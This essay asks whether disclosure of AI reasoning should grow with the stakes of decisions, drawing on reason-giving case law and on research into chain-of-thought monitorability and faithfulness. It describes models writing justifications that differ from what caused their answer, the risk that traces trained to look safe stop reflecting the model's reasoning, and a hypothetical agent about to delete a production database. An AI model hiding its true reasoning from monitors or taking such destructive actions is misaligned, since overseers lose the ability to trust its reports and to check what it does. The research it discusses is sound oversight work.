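# Should Required Transparency of AI Reasoning Scale with the Stakes of Decisions?

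## What does it mean to require transparency of an AI system's reasoning?

In many legal systems, an official who refuses a licence or stops a pension must say why. The law is more likely to require reasons, and usually requires fuller ones, when a decision has a greater effect on the person concerned. Governments and companies now give some of the same work to AI systems, which raises the question of whether the people who build and run these systems should likewise have to disclose more about how a system reached its output when the stakes are higher. Stakes here means how much a decision or action can harm or benefit those it affects, taking into account the size of the effect, how long it lasts and whether anyone can undo it.

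Governments already face this question in practice. Nevada's employment department planned to have a Google cloud service read the transcripts and evidence in disputed unemployment claims and draft a recommended ruling, which a human referee would then sign or revise. *Reason-Giving Without Reasoners*, by the law professor Pasquale (2025), discusses press reports of the plan, which aimed to cut the work from three hours to five minutes. In Britain, the Home Office has used a tool that gave visa applicants risk ratings, and the welfare department has used an opaque algorithm to pick which benefit claims to investigate. Both British examples come from *AI and Public Law*, a lecture by the UK Supreme Court justice Sales (2025).

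Three invented cases show how widely the stakes can vary. In the first, a city's AI system refuses a resident a parking permit because her proof of address is out of date. She can upload a newer bill and try again the same week. In the second, a welfare agency uses a language model to review files and, based on its assessment, ends the disability benefit a man has lived on for nine years. An appeal takes months, and he may lose his flat before anyone hears it. The third involves an AI agent, a model that acts through software tools as well as answering questions. While freeing storage space on a company's servers, it is about to run a command that will delete the production database, which holds every customer's live records. No one has applied for anything or will get a letter about the decision, and seconds after the command runs, it may be too late for an appeal to help.

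### What officials' reasons are for

Having to write reasons changes how people decide. Mr Justice Sedley observed in the English case *Regina v Universities Funding Council ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery* (1993) that giving reasons can "concentrate the decision-maker's mind on the right questions". *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving* (Kochan, 2026), a survey of reason-giving, reports that the effect is stronger when officials know that others will scrutinise what they write. An official who drafts reasons before the decision is final may find that they do not hold together, and change her mind. That benefit is lost if software drafts the reasons and the official only signs them, even though the document looks the same. Pasquale raises this worry about Nevada, where referees might approve plausible rationales to keep their measured productivity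 up.

People affected by a decision need to know the reasons for it so they can decide how to respond. Someone whose benefit has stopped cannot tell whether to appeal, or what evidence to collect, until they know whether the agency doubted their diagnosis or miscounted their savings. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Case in Brief* on its 2019 *Vavilov* judgment says that people need to understand the decisions that apply to them.

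Reasons also give judges something to examine in judicial review, where a court checks whether a public body acted lawfully, fairly and rationally but does not normally decide the case afresh. Sales notes that an English judicial review claim ordinarily involves no oral evidence and no order to hand over documents, so the court depends heavily on the public body's own account of what it did. *Early impressions from Canada v Vavilov*, a commentary on the Canadian judgment, describes a trade in which officials justify their decisions and courts respect those decisions in return. In the United States, Kochan reports, inadequate reasons are the most frequent ground on which courts reject agency decisions.

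Legitimacy is harder to define. Kochan links giving reasons to trust and to people's willingness to comply, and Sales suggests that the legitimacy of some decisions may depend as much on a transparent process as on the result. In EU law, a single duty to give reasons covers most of these purposes. Mendes, in *The Foundations of the Duty to Give Reasons and a Normative Reconstruction*, lists the duty's purposes as public understanding of how authorities use their powers, court review together with the defence of individual rights, and careful thought by the decision-maker.

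All of this treats reasons as a means to something else. The Yale law professor Mashaw (2007) argues in *Reasoned Administration* that American and European courts mostly do the same, and so overlook how a person is treated when an authority gives her no reasons. She is, in his words, "a mere object of the law or political power", when a citizen ought to count as someone able to weigh reasons for herself.

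This disagreement matters for any rule that scales transparency with stakes. If reasons are a tool for catching errors, it makes sense to put more effort into them where errors do more harm, and a city could drop them for parking permits if the trouble outweighed the gain. On Mashaw's view, the permit applicant is as much a citizen as the benefit claimant, so the city owes her some explanation too. This supports a minimum level of explanation for both, but it doesn't settle how high that minimum should be, and it allows a fuller account where more is at stake.

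Not every exercise of power needs an explanation. Kochan points out that American legislatures and juries need not explain their decisions, though agencies must. Pasquale would let automated decisions go largely unexplained where they are both simple and low in stakes, provided that a person is available to hear appeals. His examples are a driver filmed running a red light and an angler applying online for a fishing licence. The traffic ticket needs little explanation because the facts are plain, and the licence because little is at stake. A decision to end a disability benefit could be as simple as the ticket, if the claimant had moved abroad and the statute covered only residents, but the stakes would still be high.

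### Reasons and causes

In administrative law, reasons are the facts, rules and considerations that a decision-maker offers to justify a decision. A causal explanation describes what actually produced the decision, whether or not it justifies the decision. For a careful official the two mostly match, because she cites the rule she applied, but they can also differ completely.

Suppose the letter ending the man's disability benefit cites a medical report from March, which found that he can sit and concentrate for six hours, and a regulation that treats such a person as fit for desk work. Both statements are true, and together they justify the decision. Engineers then rerun his file without the report, and the model still recommends termination. When they put the report back and fill in a two-year gap in his hospital appointments, the model no longer recommends it. The recommendation therefore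 depended on the gap, and the letter justified the decision without giving the model's actual reason. A table of the numerical weights that pushed his case over some threshold could have the opposite flaw, accurately describing how the model reached its recommendation without justifying it.

Something like this happens in real models. Anthropic's *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a mathematics problem on which its language model Claude first settled on the number the calculation should reach and then worked out steps leading to it. People do this too. But Pasquale notes that generative AI is skilled at imitating the wording of past rulings, so a well-written statement of reasons is weaker evidence than it used to be that anyone worked through the case.

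### The chain of thought

One place to look for the cause is the text a model writes before its answer. A language model produces text one small piece at a time, computing each piece from all the text so far, and it tends to do better on hard problems if it writes out intermediate steps first. These steps are called its chain of thought, and the stored record of them is a reasoning trace. Developers train reasoning models to write long chains of thought before they answer or act. In the basic form of this training, the reward depends on the final result and not on the chain of thought.

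*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, gives a technical argument that a model's written reasoning can be part of how it reaches its answer. In nearly all leading models, information moves only upward through a fixed stack of layers each time the model computes a piece of text. A result from the top of the stack can re-enter at the bottom only if the model writes it out and then reads it. Any long enough series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. Because models learn from human language, people can by default understand that text.

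The argument covers only tasks hard enough that the model has to write out its reasoning. When a model can reach its answer without writing, the text may leave out what mattered, and even on hard tasks some of the relevant reasoning may never appear. This complicates a rule based on stakes, because it is the difficulty of a task that forces a model to show its reasoning. A model might need pages to work out a contested benefit entitlement but only one line to delete a database. Korbak and colleagues themselves warn that not every dangerous action will require reasoning, especially as people entrust AI systems with more high-stakes tasks.

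### What an observer can see, and what it proves

The public, or even the agency that runs a system, may never see a chain of thought as the model wrote it. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) sorts what they might see into four access tiers, ordered by how close they are to the model's computation.

| Access tier | What it contains | In the disability case |
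|---|---|---|
| I. Internal computation | Activations (the numbers passing between a network's layers) and the causal pathways through them | Measurements that engineers take while the model processes the man's file |
| II. Raw reasoning trace | The text the model generates before its final answer, unedited | Several pages of working, including doubts about the March report |
| III. Processed reasoning trace | A summary, or a filtered or compressed version | Half a page that the developer's software produces from the working |
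| IV. User-facing explanation | The final explanation in an interface or report | The paragraph in the letter |

Each step down the table can lose information about the model's reasoning. A summary may omit the hedging, backtracking and self-correction that a reader would need to judge the model's confidence, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. A user-facing explanation may be written more for clarity, compliance with company policy or persuasion than for fidelity. Li and colleagues ran experiments only on the first two tiers, so their account of what the lower tiers lose is plausible but untested. These losses also matter legally, because if a developer releases only summaries, a welfare agency that buys its model cannot give a claimant or a court anything better than Tier III, even if a statute requires it.

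Li and colleagues also define four properties that people often conflate when they call a model's reasoning transparent. Visibility, the weakest, requires only that an observer have access to some record of reasoning, however poor. Mechanistic faithfulness, or faithfulness for short, relates the trace to the computation. A step in the trace is faithful if the model's activations encode its content and that encoding helps cause the output. The sentence about the March report would fail the second condition.

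Behavioural monitorability depends on the monitor. A behaviour is monitorable for a given class of monitor if such a monitor detects it from the trace or the response more accurately than a simple baseline, such as always guessing the most common answer. The test has to use cases that played no part in setting up the monitor. Mechanistic localizability means that researchers can isolate a compact part of the model and predictably change the behaviour by intervening on that part. A real computation can fail this requirement because it may be spread across the network.

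Li and colleagues mainly claim that evidence for faithfulness does not establish monitorability, or the reverse. They support this with one experiment in which a monitor failed and another in which a monitor succeeded but the result did not settle whether the traces were faithful. The running cases suggest why this distinction would matter for a law. The benefit claimant needs faithfulness because he wants to challenge the actual reason his claim was denied. The company with the agent mostly needs to catch the delete command before it runs, and a monitor that reads the command and ignores the trace could be enough.

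### Four ways to ask for more

"More transparency as the stakes rise" can mean at least four things. One is that a duty to explain applies more often when the stakes are higher, so that it covers the benefit decision but perhaps not the permit. English law works partly like this. Sales explains that public bodies have no general duty to give reasons, but a statute may impose one and fairness may require one in the circumstances. A second meaning is that the explanation must be fuller. According to Ruel (2021), Canadian law does both, because a decision's importance affects whether procedural protections exist and how far they extend, and more important decisions need more thorough reasons. In EU law too, Mendes writes, the content of the duty varies with the circumstances, including the substance of the measure and the interest of the people concerned in an explanation.

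The audience could also widen. Decision-level transparency is disclosure about one decision, usually to the person it affects. System-level transparency is disclosure about how a system works across all its decisions, usually to regulators, auditors or the public. The fourth possibility is to require stronger proof of faithfulness. Whoever relies on a trace or a letter would have to show, by tests like the engineers' reruns, that the stated reasons determined the outcome. The burden might fall on the developer, which builds the model, or on the deployer, which uses it to decide or act.

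Each of the four could increase with the stakes while the others stay the same. The disability claimant might get a long explanation and an independent test of its faithfulness, while the audience stays small to protect his medical history. The database agent might not need to give an explanation beforehand, only a trace that a monitor can check in the second before the command runs. The question is therefore which of the four should increase with the stakes, and for whom.

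Showing users a model's reasoning can conflict with keeping that reasoning accurate. Korbak and colleagues decline to recommend that developers show chains of thought to users, because doing so could create legal and reputational pressure to train the text to "look safe". Such training may break the connection between what a model writes and what it does. A law that gave every claimant the raw chain of thought might therefore make it less reliable after a few years.

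## When must officials give reasons, and how full must they be?

In the late 1960s, New York residents who had lost their welfare payments, or were about to, sued the state and the city. The city responded with a new procedure. A caseworker who doubted that a recipient still qualified had to discuss it with the recipient. A supervisor then wrote to the recipient with the reasons for stopping the payments, and she had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file. She could send that official a written statement but could not appear in person or question the people whose evidence counted against her. If the official agreed with the supervisor, the payments stopped at once, and a full hearing came only afterwards.

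In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court ruled that a state must hold a hearing before it stops someone's welfare payments. Justice Brennan relied on the Due Process Clause, which forbids a state to take anyone's life, liberty or property without fair procedure. How much procedure is fair depends partly on how much the person may lose, and for someone on welfare the loss could be "the very means by which to live while he waits". Brennan also adopted the trial court's view that the stakes were "simply too high" to stop the payments before the recipient could answer the case against her.

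Under *Goldberg*, officials must give welfare recipients reasons in the advance notice, so that they can prepare, and again in the decision. The decision must also identify the evidence behind it. Together, the reasons and evidence show that the decision rests on the law and on what came out at the hearing. Brennan did not require a full opinion or formal findings, partly because recipients could still have a complete review later. The high stakes led to a firm duty to give reasons, but the reasons could be fairly short.

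### Weighing a safeguard against its cost

Six years later the Court was less generous. George Eldridge, whose situation was close to that of the man in the invented disability case, had received disability benefits since 1968 for chronic anxiety and back strain. In 1972 the agency wrote to him that it thought his disability had ended, gave its reasons and invited him to respond. He answered that he had arthritis of the spine, not a strained back, and that the agency already had enough evidence to show he was disabled. It stopped the benefits anyway. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but people in his position were waiting more than a year after their last payment for a decision.

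Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, held for the majority that a later hearing was enough. His opinion set out three factors for deciding what procedure the Constitution requires. One is the private interest that the decision affects. Another is the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, together with the probable value of any further safeguard. The last is the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would take. One can write the test as an inequality, under which a safeguard is required if

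(p₀ − p₁) × L > C

Here p₀ is the share of cases the agency gets wrong without the safeguard, p₁ is the share it gets wrong with it, L is the average loss from a wrong decision, and C is the cost of the safeguard per case. The left side is the errors avoided times the loss per error. The invented figures below illustrate the test for individually written reasons in two kinds of decision.

| Per 1,000 cases | Parking permit | Disability benefit |
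|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions that the reasons prevent | 20 | 20 |
| Loss from each wrong decision | $50 | $10,000 |
| Total loss prevented | $1,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of writing the reasons | $40,000 | $40,000 |

On these figures the benefit claimants would get individual reasons and the permit applicants would not. But courts don't do this arithmetic. The parties gave Powell figures for how often claimants won on appeal, which ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on the cases counted. He called such statistics relevant but not controlling. He put no figure on the cost of extra hearings, saying only that it "would not be insubstantial". He judged Eldridge's loss by comparison with *Goldberg*. Disability benefits do not depend on need, so a claimant might have savings or other family income, and could turn to welfare if not.

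The inequality still helps to explain why high stakes were not enough for Eldridge. It multiplies the loss by the errors that a safeguard prevents, so a safeguard that prevents none is never required, however large the loss. Powell thought that disability decisions depended mostly on doctors' written reports, which an oral hearing would do little to improve. The agency also already sent claimants its provisional reasons and a summary of the evidence, and let their representatives see everything it had relied on. In the Court's view, cheap safeguards such as giving reasons helped make an expensive oral hearing unnecessary.

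The loss in the inequality is also an average. Powell wrote that procedural rules depend on the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice Brennan, now in dissent, noted from the record that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, creditors had taken their furniture, and the parents and children were sleeping in one bed. A rule that sorts AI decisions into classes by their usual stakes would likewise overlook people who stand to lose much more than usual.

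The cost of giving reasons can also change. If a language model could draft individual reasons for 50 cents a letter, the permit office would spend $500 per 1,000 cases to prevent $1,000 of loss, and the test would favour giving reasons for parking permits too. But the cheaper letters would still have to prevent the 20 errors, and they might not if officials signed them unread. The inequality also gives no weight to an explanation that would not have changed the result. Mashaw thinks people should have an explanation anyway, and describes the *Mathews* test as part of a social welfare calculation.

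### Where the duty begins

The Due Process Clause protects only interests that count as life, liberty or property, so many people who want something from a federal agency have no constitutional right to reasons. The Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute that governs how federal agencies work, gives them a modest statutory right to them. Under section 555(e) of title 5 of the US Code, an agency that denies a written request made in connection with one of its proceedings must promptly notify the person. The notice must include a brief statement of the grounds, unless the agency is affirming an earlier denial or the denial is self-explanatory. These duties don't depend on how much the request matters. After a formal hearing, however, the Act requires findings and reasons on all the material issues of fact, law or discretion.

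English common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, places no general duty on officials to give reasons, but there are exceptions. One comes from *Doody* (1993), a case about prisoners serving mandatory life sentences. After receiving the judges' recommendations, the Home Secretary, a politician, decided how long each prisoner had to serve as punishment. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that if he departed from their recommendation, he had to tell the prisoner why and show, in the words that Sales quotes, "how his mind is working".

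The Institute of Dental Surgery lost its case, also from 1993, in which Mr Justice Sedley observed that reasons concentrate the mind. A funding council had given the institute's research a low rating without explaining why, and the institute lost money as a result. The court accepted that fairness requires reasons where a decision affects an interest that the law values as highly as personal liberty, or where the result looks so odd that it needs explaining. An expert judgement about the quality of research met neither condition, even though it affected the institute's funding. Sales adds that the law usually implies a duty to give reasons where a body acts much as a court does. He cites a 1991 case about the Civil Service Appeal Board, which had awarded a dismissed prison officer surprisingly little compensation without giving reasons.

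In *Baker* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada made a decision's importance to the person affected an explicit factor in what fairness requires. Mavis Baker, a Jamaican citizen, had lived in Canada for more than a decade without permanent status and had four children there. Facing deportation, she asked to stay on humanitarian grounds, and an immigration officer refused in a letter that gave no reasons. The Court held that fairness required a written explanation for a decision that mattered so much to her. The other factors it considered were the nature of the decision, the statutory scheme, any expectations that officials had created and the agency's own choice of procedure.

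In *Baker*, the Supreme Court of Canada accepted another officer's notes on the file as the explanation for an official's decision, then overturned the decision because of what the notes showed. The Court recalled in *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) that the officer had relied on irrelevant stereotypes and ignored relevant evidence, which led to a finding of apparent bias. Without the notes, Baker would have had little to show a court. Even so, Daly (2021) notes in *Vavilov and the Culture of Justification in Contemporary Administrative Law* that Canada has no general common-law duty to give reasons, though officials often write detailed ones because they want their decisions to survive judicial review.

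In *Osmond* (1986), a public servant had failed to win a promotion and an appeal board would not tell him why. Australia's High Court refused to create a general duty to give reasons, though it left room for exceptions in special circumstances. But a 1977 federal statute lets people affected by many federal decisions request a written statement of the findings, evidence and reasons. The request triggers the duty, whether the decision is large or small.

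The European Union imposes a general duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, including both legislation and decisions about individuals, to state the reasons for them. Article 41 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights makes giving reasons part of a right to good administration. Mashaw reports that the European Ombudsman's code of administrative conduct applies the duty to any decision that may adversely affect a private person, and rules out brief or vague grounds and decisions without individual reasoning.

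German law also imposes a general duty to give reasons, with exceptions. Under section 39 of the Administrative Procedure Act of 1976, a written or electronic administrative decision must come with its essential factual and legal grounds. An agency can omit them if the decision grants a request and doesn't affect anyone else's rights, or if the person already knows the agency's view. It can also omit them when it issues similar decisions in large numbers or uses automatic equipment to issue them, unless the circumstances of the individual case call for reasons. A refused parking permit might fall within this last exemption. The stakes can still matter, because a serious effect on someone could be a circumstance that calls for reasons.

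Mashaw compares the American and EU rules and finds that they are worded differently but rest on similar reasoning. In the United States, people get reasons as part of a hearing, which they are given so that they can defend a legal entitlement. Where no hearing is due, courts still want reasons so that they can review the decision. In *Overton Park* (1971), the Supreme Court acknowledged that no law required the Secretary of Transportation to explain at the time why he had approved the route of a motorway through a park. It still sent the case back, because judges could not review his decision without knowing its basis.

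The EU's Court of Justice reasoned along the same lines in *Heylens* (1987), where the French authorities had refused to recognise a Belgian football trainer's diploma. He had a treaty right to work in another member state, but unless he knew why they had refused, he could not properly defend that right or judge whether going to court was worthwhile. Mashaw calls the right to reasons "derivative" in both systems.

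Mashaw points to two provisions that fit this account badly. The EU treaty requires reasons for general legislation, which individuals often cannot challenge in court. And in a concurring opinion, a US Supreme Court justice read section 555(e) as requiring reasons in some cases where no court would review the substance of the decision. Mashaw takes these provisions as clues that governments owe citizens reasons as such. They do not prove his point, because legislators could equally have written them just to keep administrators careful. But neither requirement depends on how much anyone has to lose.

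The stakes therefore strongly affect whether officials must give reasons in some jurisdictions and hardly affect it in others. British and Canadian judges use the stakes to decide whether a person gets any reasons. The EU treaty and section 555(e) require reasons for minor decisions too, so under those rules the stakes affect, at most, how much the reasons must contain.

### Reasons that "must reflect the stakes"

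The Supreme Court of Canada has explicitly tied the depth of reasons to the stakes of a decision. The case concerned Alexander Vavilov, who was born in Toronto to two Russian spies living under false names. The official responsible for citizenship records decided that he was not a Canadian citizen and cancelled his citizenship certificate. The Court found her decision unreasonable and used the case to restate how judges should review administrative decisions. It wrote in paragraph 133 that when a decision severely affects someone's rights and interests, the reasons "must reflect the stakes". The Court counted decisions that threaten a person's life, liberty, dignity or livelihood among these.

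The requirement concerns content more than length. Officials must explain why a harsh decision best reflects what the legislature intended, and their reasons must show that they considered the consequences and found them justified on the facts and the law. Suppose the welfare agency sends the disability claimant ten pages on his medical evidence but never mentions that he may lose his flat. That letter could still fail the requirement, while a shorter one might meet it by addressing the hardship and explaining why the statute nonetheless required the benefit to end.

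Other parts of the judgment apply whatever the stakes. Officials need not answer every argument, because that would paralyse them, but they must deal with the central ones. They must also explain any departure from a long-standing practice. *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov*, a post on Daly's blog Administrative Law Matters, lists central arguments, departures from long-standing practice and harsh consequences among the situations in which merely having some reasons is not enough. It also observes that the court decides for itself whether the consequences are harsh, so an agency cannot lighten its duty by calling a decision minor. A law that scaled AI transparency with stakes would also have to settle who judges the stakes, since a deployer that classified its own decisions would have a strong incentive to rate them low.

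The Court applied paragraph 133 in *Pepa*, decided in June 2025. Torys' *Don’t just do it—justify it!* (2025), a law firm's bulletin, sets out the facts. Dorinela Pepa arrived in Canada with a permanent resident visa as her father's dependent child and told an officer that she had recently married. Her change of status led to a hearing, and her visa expired before it began. The immigration board ordered her removal and barred her for five years from Canada, where her family now lived. She tried to appeal under a provision for foreign nationals who hold a permanent resident visa. The appeal body replied that it had no power to hear her because she no longer held one.

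Seven of the nine judges would have allowed her appeal, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary. The majority found that the appeal body had relied on precedents about an older provision or different facts without explaining why they applied, and had not examined the text, context and purpose of the provision at issue. *A Pepa Talk on Reasonableness Review and Remedies*, published by Administrative Law Matters, quotes Justice Martin as writing that the stakes were lower than in criminal law but "nonetheless severe". The reasons did not show, as they should have, that the appeal body had considered whether such harsh personal consequences were justified.

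It is hard to tell how much the stakes affected the result in *Pepa*. The other two failures were serious, and a decision that rests on inapplicable precedents would be vulnerable even if much less were at stake. The remedy also caused disagreement. The majority did not send the question back for better reasons, because it thought that only one reading of the provision was reasonable. Under that reading, according to the Supreme Court of Canada's summary, a visa valid on arrival was enough. Justice Rowe would have returned the question to the appeal body, which knew the immigration scheme better and could more easily foresee the effects on other provisions that refer to visa holders. Daly agreed, calling the majority's approach "stark-naked correctness review". They worry that a court that demands fuller reasons may end up making the decision itself.

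### Standard wording

*Vavilov* also changed how courts treat boilerplate. Under the earlier case law, judges could supply reasons that officials had left out. Canadian Lawyer's *Recent F.C. ruling held that SCC's decision in Vavilov raised the bar* describes how judges turned a ticked box on an immigration refusal into a full explanation this way. Administrative Law Matters reports that courts now treat conclusions without real analysis as no reasons at all.

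In some of the rulings, heavy caseloads did not excuse officials from properly justifying decisions about people with a great deal to lose. Administrative Law Matters' *Refreshing the Places Other Frameworks Cannot Reach* describes *Mitchell* (2023), about a woman who had received emergency income support during the pandemic. Her employer had put her on Covid leave after she was diagnosed with an illness, and medical delays kept her from returning for months. She explained this to the tax agency, but an officer found her ineligible for having left her job voluntarily and did not address her account. The court held the decision unreasonable. In *Smit* (2023), an adjudicator in a scheme that produced almost 2,000 decisions a year upheld a roadside penalty for drink-driving without properly justifying why he went ahead without the police video, which could have settled what happened. The court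 set that decision aside as well.

The courts apply the same minimum where no one's livelihood is in danger. The oil company Shell disputed Alberta's decision to disallow some costs in calculating Shell's royalties, and asked the energy minister to convene a dispute committee. The minister took three years to answer, then refused with little more than a statement that Shell's reading was inconsistent with the regulations. Alberta's Court of Appeal found the refusal unreasonable because the minister had shown no reasoning. Shell is not a vulnerable party, so the ruling depended on the serious argument it had raised and the lack of a real answer.

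Not every court has taken this approach. In 2023 an Ontario court upheld a professional body's order that the psychologist Jordan Peterson take coaching about his public statements, although the body had said little about his constitutional right to free expression. The judge reasoned that a committee that screens complaints need not discuss such a right in detail. Newfoundland's Court of Appeal had just held a similar committee to a higher standard, partly because its written caution could affect a lawyer's later career. Daly thinks the Ontario decision was wrong. The two cases leave it unclear how far the kind of proceeding can reduce the detail that the stakes would otherwise require in the reasons.

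The Irish Supreme Court has also criticized formulaic reasons. Administrative Law Matters' *Responsive Reasons in Administrative Law* quotes the court's decision in *Balz* (2019), in which the planning board had dismissed a relevant objection as irrelevant. The board's decision began by declaring that it had considered everything it should and nothing it should not. The court called this "administrative throat-clearing" and warned that language meant to protect a decision from challenge may also make it harder to understand. A language model could adapt such language to each applicant's name and circumstances without adding any reasoning.

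### Disputed issues, context and reliance

Elsewhere, how full reasons must be often depends on something other than the stakes. The leading English statement of this approach comes from *South Bucks District Council v Porter (No 2)* (2004). Linda Porter lived in a mobile home on her own land in the green belt, where planning rules restrict building. A planning inspector allowed her to stay because of her poor health. The council argued that his reasons were inadequate, but the House of Lords upheld them. Lord Brown explained that reasons must be intelligible and must resolve the main points in dispute, but can be brief, with the detail "depending entirely on the nature of the issues falling for decision".

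Porter's home was at stake, but a short explanation was enough because the issue was narrow. A few sentences might also be enough for a disability claimant who had lost his entitlement by moving abroad. The agency would have to give a fuller explanation in a dispute over conflicting medical reports, even if the sum were small.

EU courts consider several factors together when deciding how full reasons must be. In *Commission v Sytraval* (1998), the Court of Justice found that the European Commission had not sufficiently explained why it rejected competitors' complaint that France was subsidising its post office's security business. The required detail varies with the measure and with people's interest in an explanation, as Mendes notes. It also varies with what the reader already knows, so a short decision may be adequate for a company that has followed the proceedings from the start. The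 stakes can count as part of the affected person's interest, but they have no fixed weight. *Reasoned A(I)dministration*, an article on applying the duty to give reasons where EU bodies rely on AI, concludes that the duty is a useful starting point but leaves several aspects unclear.

In the United States, a change of policy can call for a fuller explanation. The Federal Communications Commission had long tolerated isolated swear words on television, then decided that even one could be indecent. In *FCC v. Fox* (2009), the Supreme Court held that an agency must acknowledge a change of policy and give good reasons for the new one, but need not justify it more fully merely because it is new. The agency must give more detail if it now contradicts its earlier findings of fact, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. Reliance is closely related to stakes, because people who have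 planned around a rule lose more when it changes. But reliance also depends on what officials previously led people to expect, as does the requirement in *Vavilov* to explain departures from long-standing practice.

A welfare agency that replaced its human assessors with a model could face this kind of duty without intending to change its practice. If the model treated gaps in hospital appointments as evidence of recovery, and the assessors never had, a claimant would have a strong argument that the agency had departed from its practice, and the agency would have to know about the departure before it could explain it.

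### High stakes and no reasons

The law does not always require fuller reasons when the stakes are higher. In England and the United States, a jury can convict someone of murder and never has to explain why. Pardon boards and enforcement agencies can also leave people facing very serious consequences while giving few reasons, or none that a court will examine.

Juries give no reasons for their verdicts, partly because twelve people may reach the same verdict by different routes. Secrecy also lets jurors speak freely and protects them from pressure. The public evidence and the judge's instructions give the defendant some idea of why the jury convicted. The European Court of Human Rights considered whether such safeguards were enough in *Taxquet v Belgium* (2010). A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet over the murder of a politician, answering only yes or no to a list of questions. The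 Court accepted that a jury need not give reasons, but it found the trial unfair because the questions and the indictment were too vague for him to understand why the jury had found him guilty.

Canadian law treats collective decisions similarly. The Supreme Court of Canada explained in *Vavilov* that a city council that passes a by-law, or a law society that decides by a vote, may produce no single set of reasons. Courts then look for the basis of the decision in the debates, the policy documents and the rest of the record. If they cannot find it there, they must focus their review on the outcome.

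Officials may not have to give reasons for refusing clemency. Dumschat, a prisoner serving a life sentence in Connecticut, asked the state's Board of Pardons to shorten it. The Board granted about three-quarters of such requests but refused his without explanation. In 1981 the US Supreme Court held that the Constitution did not entitle him to an explanation, because state law set no conditions under which he had a right to a shorter sentence. The Board's record of granting most requests did not create such a right. The disability claimant, by contrast, has a statutory right to the benefit for as long as he meets its conditions.

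A third argument applies to decisions not to enforce the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection because it had never approved them for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges should presume they cannot review such refusals. An agency must weigh its budget, priorities and chances of success, which it knows better than a court does. When it declines to act, it also generally uses no coercive power over anyone's liberty or property. The agency had explained its refusal in a letter, but the prisoners could not get a court to review that explanation.

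These examples show that higher stakes don't always bring fuller reasons. They are consistent with a narrower claim, that stakes matter when an official applies legal standards to a person who has an entitlement under them. Many of the automated decisions governments now make, including those about benefits, visas and taxes, are of this kind. An agency can't use Dumschat's case to justify leaving them unexplained, because whether someone has an entitlement depends on the statute, not on whether a person or a model decides.

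The arguments for letting juries decide without giving reasons apply poorly to AI models. Twelve runs of one model lack the varied experience of twelve citizens, and a model needs no protection from angry relatives. Korbak and colleagues raise a faintly similar concern, that showing chains of thought to users could create pressure to make the chains look safe. The approach in *Taxquet* is more useful, because it allows precise questions to partly substitute for reasons. An agency could have a model answer a fixed series of questions about each claim, such as whether the claimant can sit for six hours, and give the claimant the answers. He would at least know which finding to dispute, although the answers would not prove what had caused the result.

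The argument from enforcement discretion applies more fully to algorithms. The welfare department that uses an algorithm to choose which claims to investigate cannot investigate them all, and it would gain little by writing to everyone it does not investigate. The argument is weaker for the people it does investigate, because the department is exercising power over them. The Court in *Chaney* also had in mind officials who balance priorities that shift from case to case. An algorithm that scores every claim the same way instead applies a general policy, which the department could disclose to an auditor even if it had good reason to keep it from people planning fraud.

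## Who is owed the reasons?

Officials can owe several people reasons for the same decision and tell each of them a different amount. A welfare department might show an auditor how its algorithm scores claims while telling claimants much less. Courts have limited this practice in national security cases, where a government wants to act against someone without revealing its informants or methods.

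### What a suspect must know

In 2006 the British Home Secretary made a control order against a man known as AF, restricting his liberty without a criminal trial. The law required reasonable grounds to suspect he had been involved in terrorism-related activity. A judge reviewed the order, but the essence of the case against AF was secret. The House of Lords' *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF* (2009) describes a procedure in which the people involved saw different parts of the file.

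| Reader | What they saw | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| AF and his own lawyers | The open material only | Give evidence and make arguments in the open hearing |
| Special advocate, a lawyer appointed to represent AF's interests | The open and the secret material | Question witnesses and argue for more disclosure, but not normally consult AF after seeing the secret material |
| Judge | The open and the secret material | Decide whether the order was justified |

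A judge in another control order case said that special advocates could usually test whether the secret evidence was reliable and consistent, and suggest innocent explanations for it. But they could not put forward an explanation that only the suspect knew. Suppose the evidence placed AF at a particular house one night. An advocate could ask whether the informant had a grudge, but if AF had gone there to repair a boiler, only he could say so, and nobody could ask him about it.

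The House of Lords first considered AF's case in 2007, and its judges disagreed about whether the procedure was fair. Lord Hoffmann thought special advocates gave suspects enough protection. He argued that without them, the government would have to reveal material that a judge thought should stay secret, or risk losing an order it considered necessary to prevent terrorism. Lord Bingham thought someone facing severe consequences had to know enough of the case against him to answer it. The other three judges thought whether the procedure was fair would vary from case to case.

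In February 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the same question in a case about terrorism suspects Britain had detained without trial. It held that a special advocate could do nothing useful for a detainee who knew too little about the allegations to give instructions. The court gave the example of a detainee accused of attending a terrorist training camp at a stated place between stated dates, who could offer an alibi without learning who had reported him. But if a detainee received only general assertions, and the decision rested entirely or decisively on secret evidence, the hearing was unfair.

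AF's case returned to the House of Lords that year, and all nine judges allowed his appeal, as Macdonald reported in *New Judgment* (2009). Lord Phillips held that a suspect must receive this minimum, often called the gist, however strong the secret evidence. One reason he gave was that nobody can be sure telling the suspect would make no difference.

The government had argued that a control order was less serious than detention, so fairness required less. Lord Phillips agreed that the requirements of a fair trial depend partly on what is at stake, and he saw some force in the argument where restrictions fell far short of detention, but he did not think it lowered the minimum of disclosure. The stakes could therefore affect other parts of the procedure, but someone under a control order was as entitled to the gist as a detainee was.

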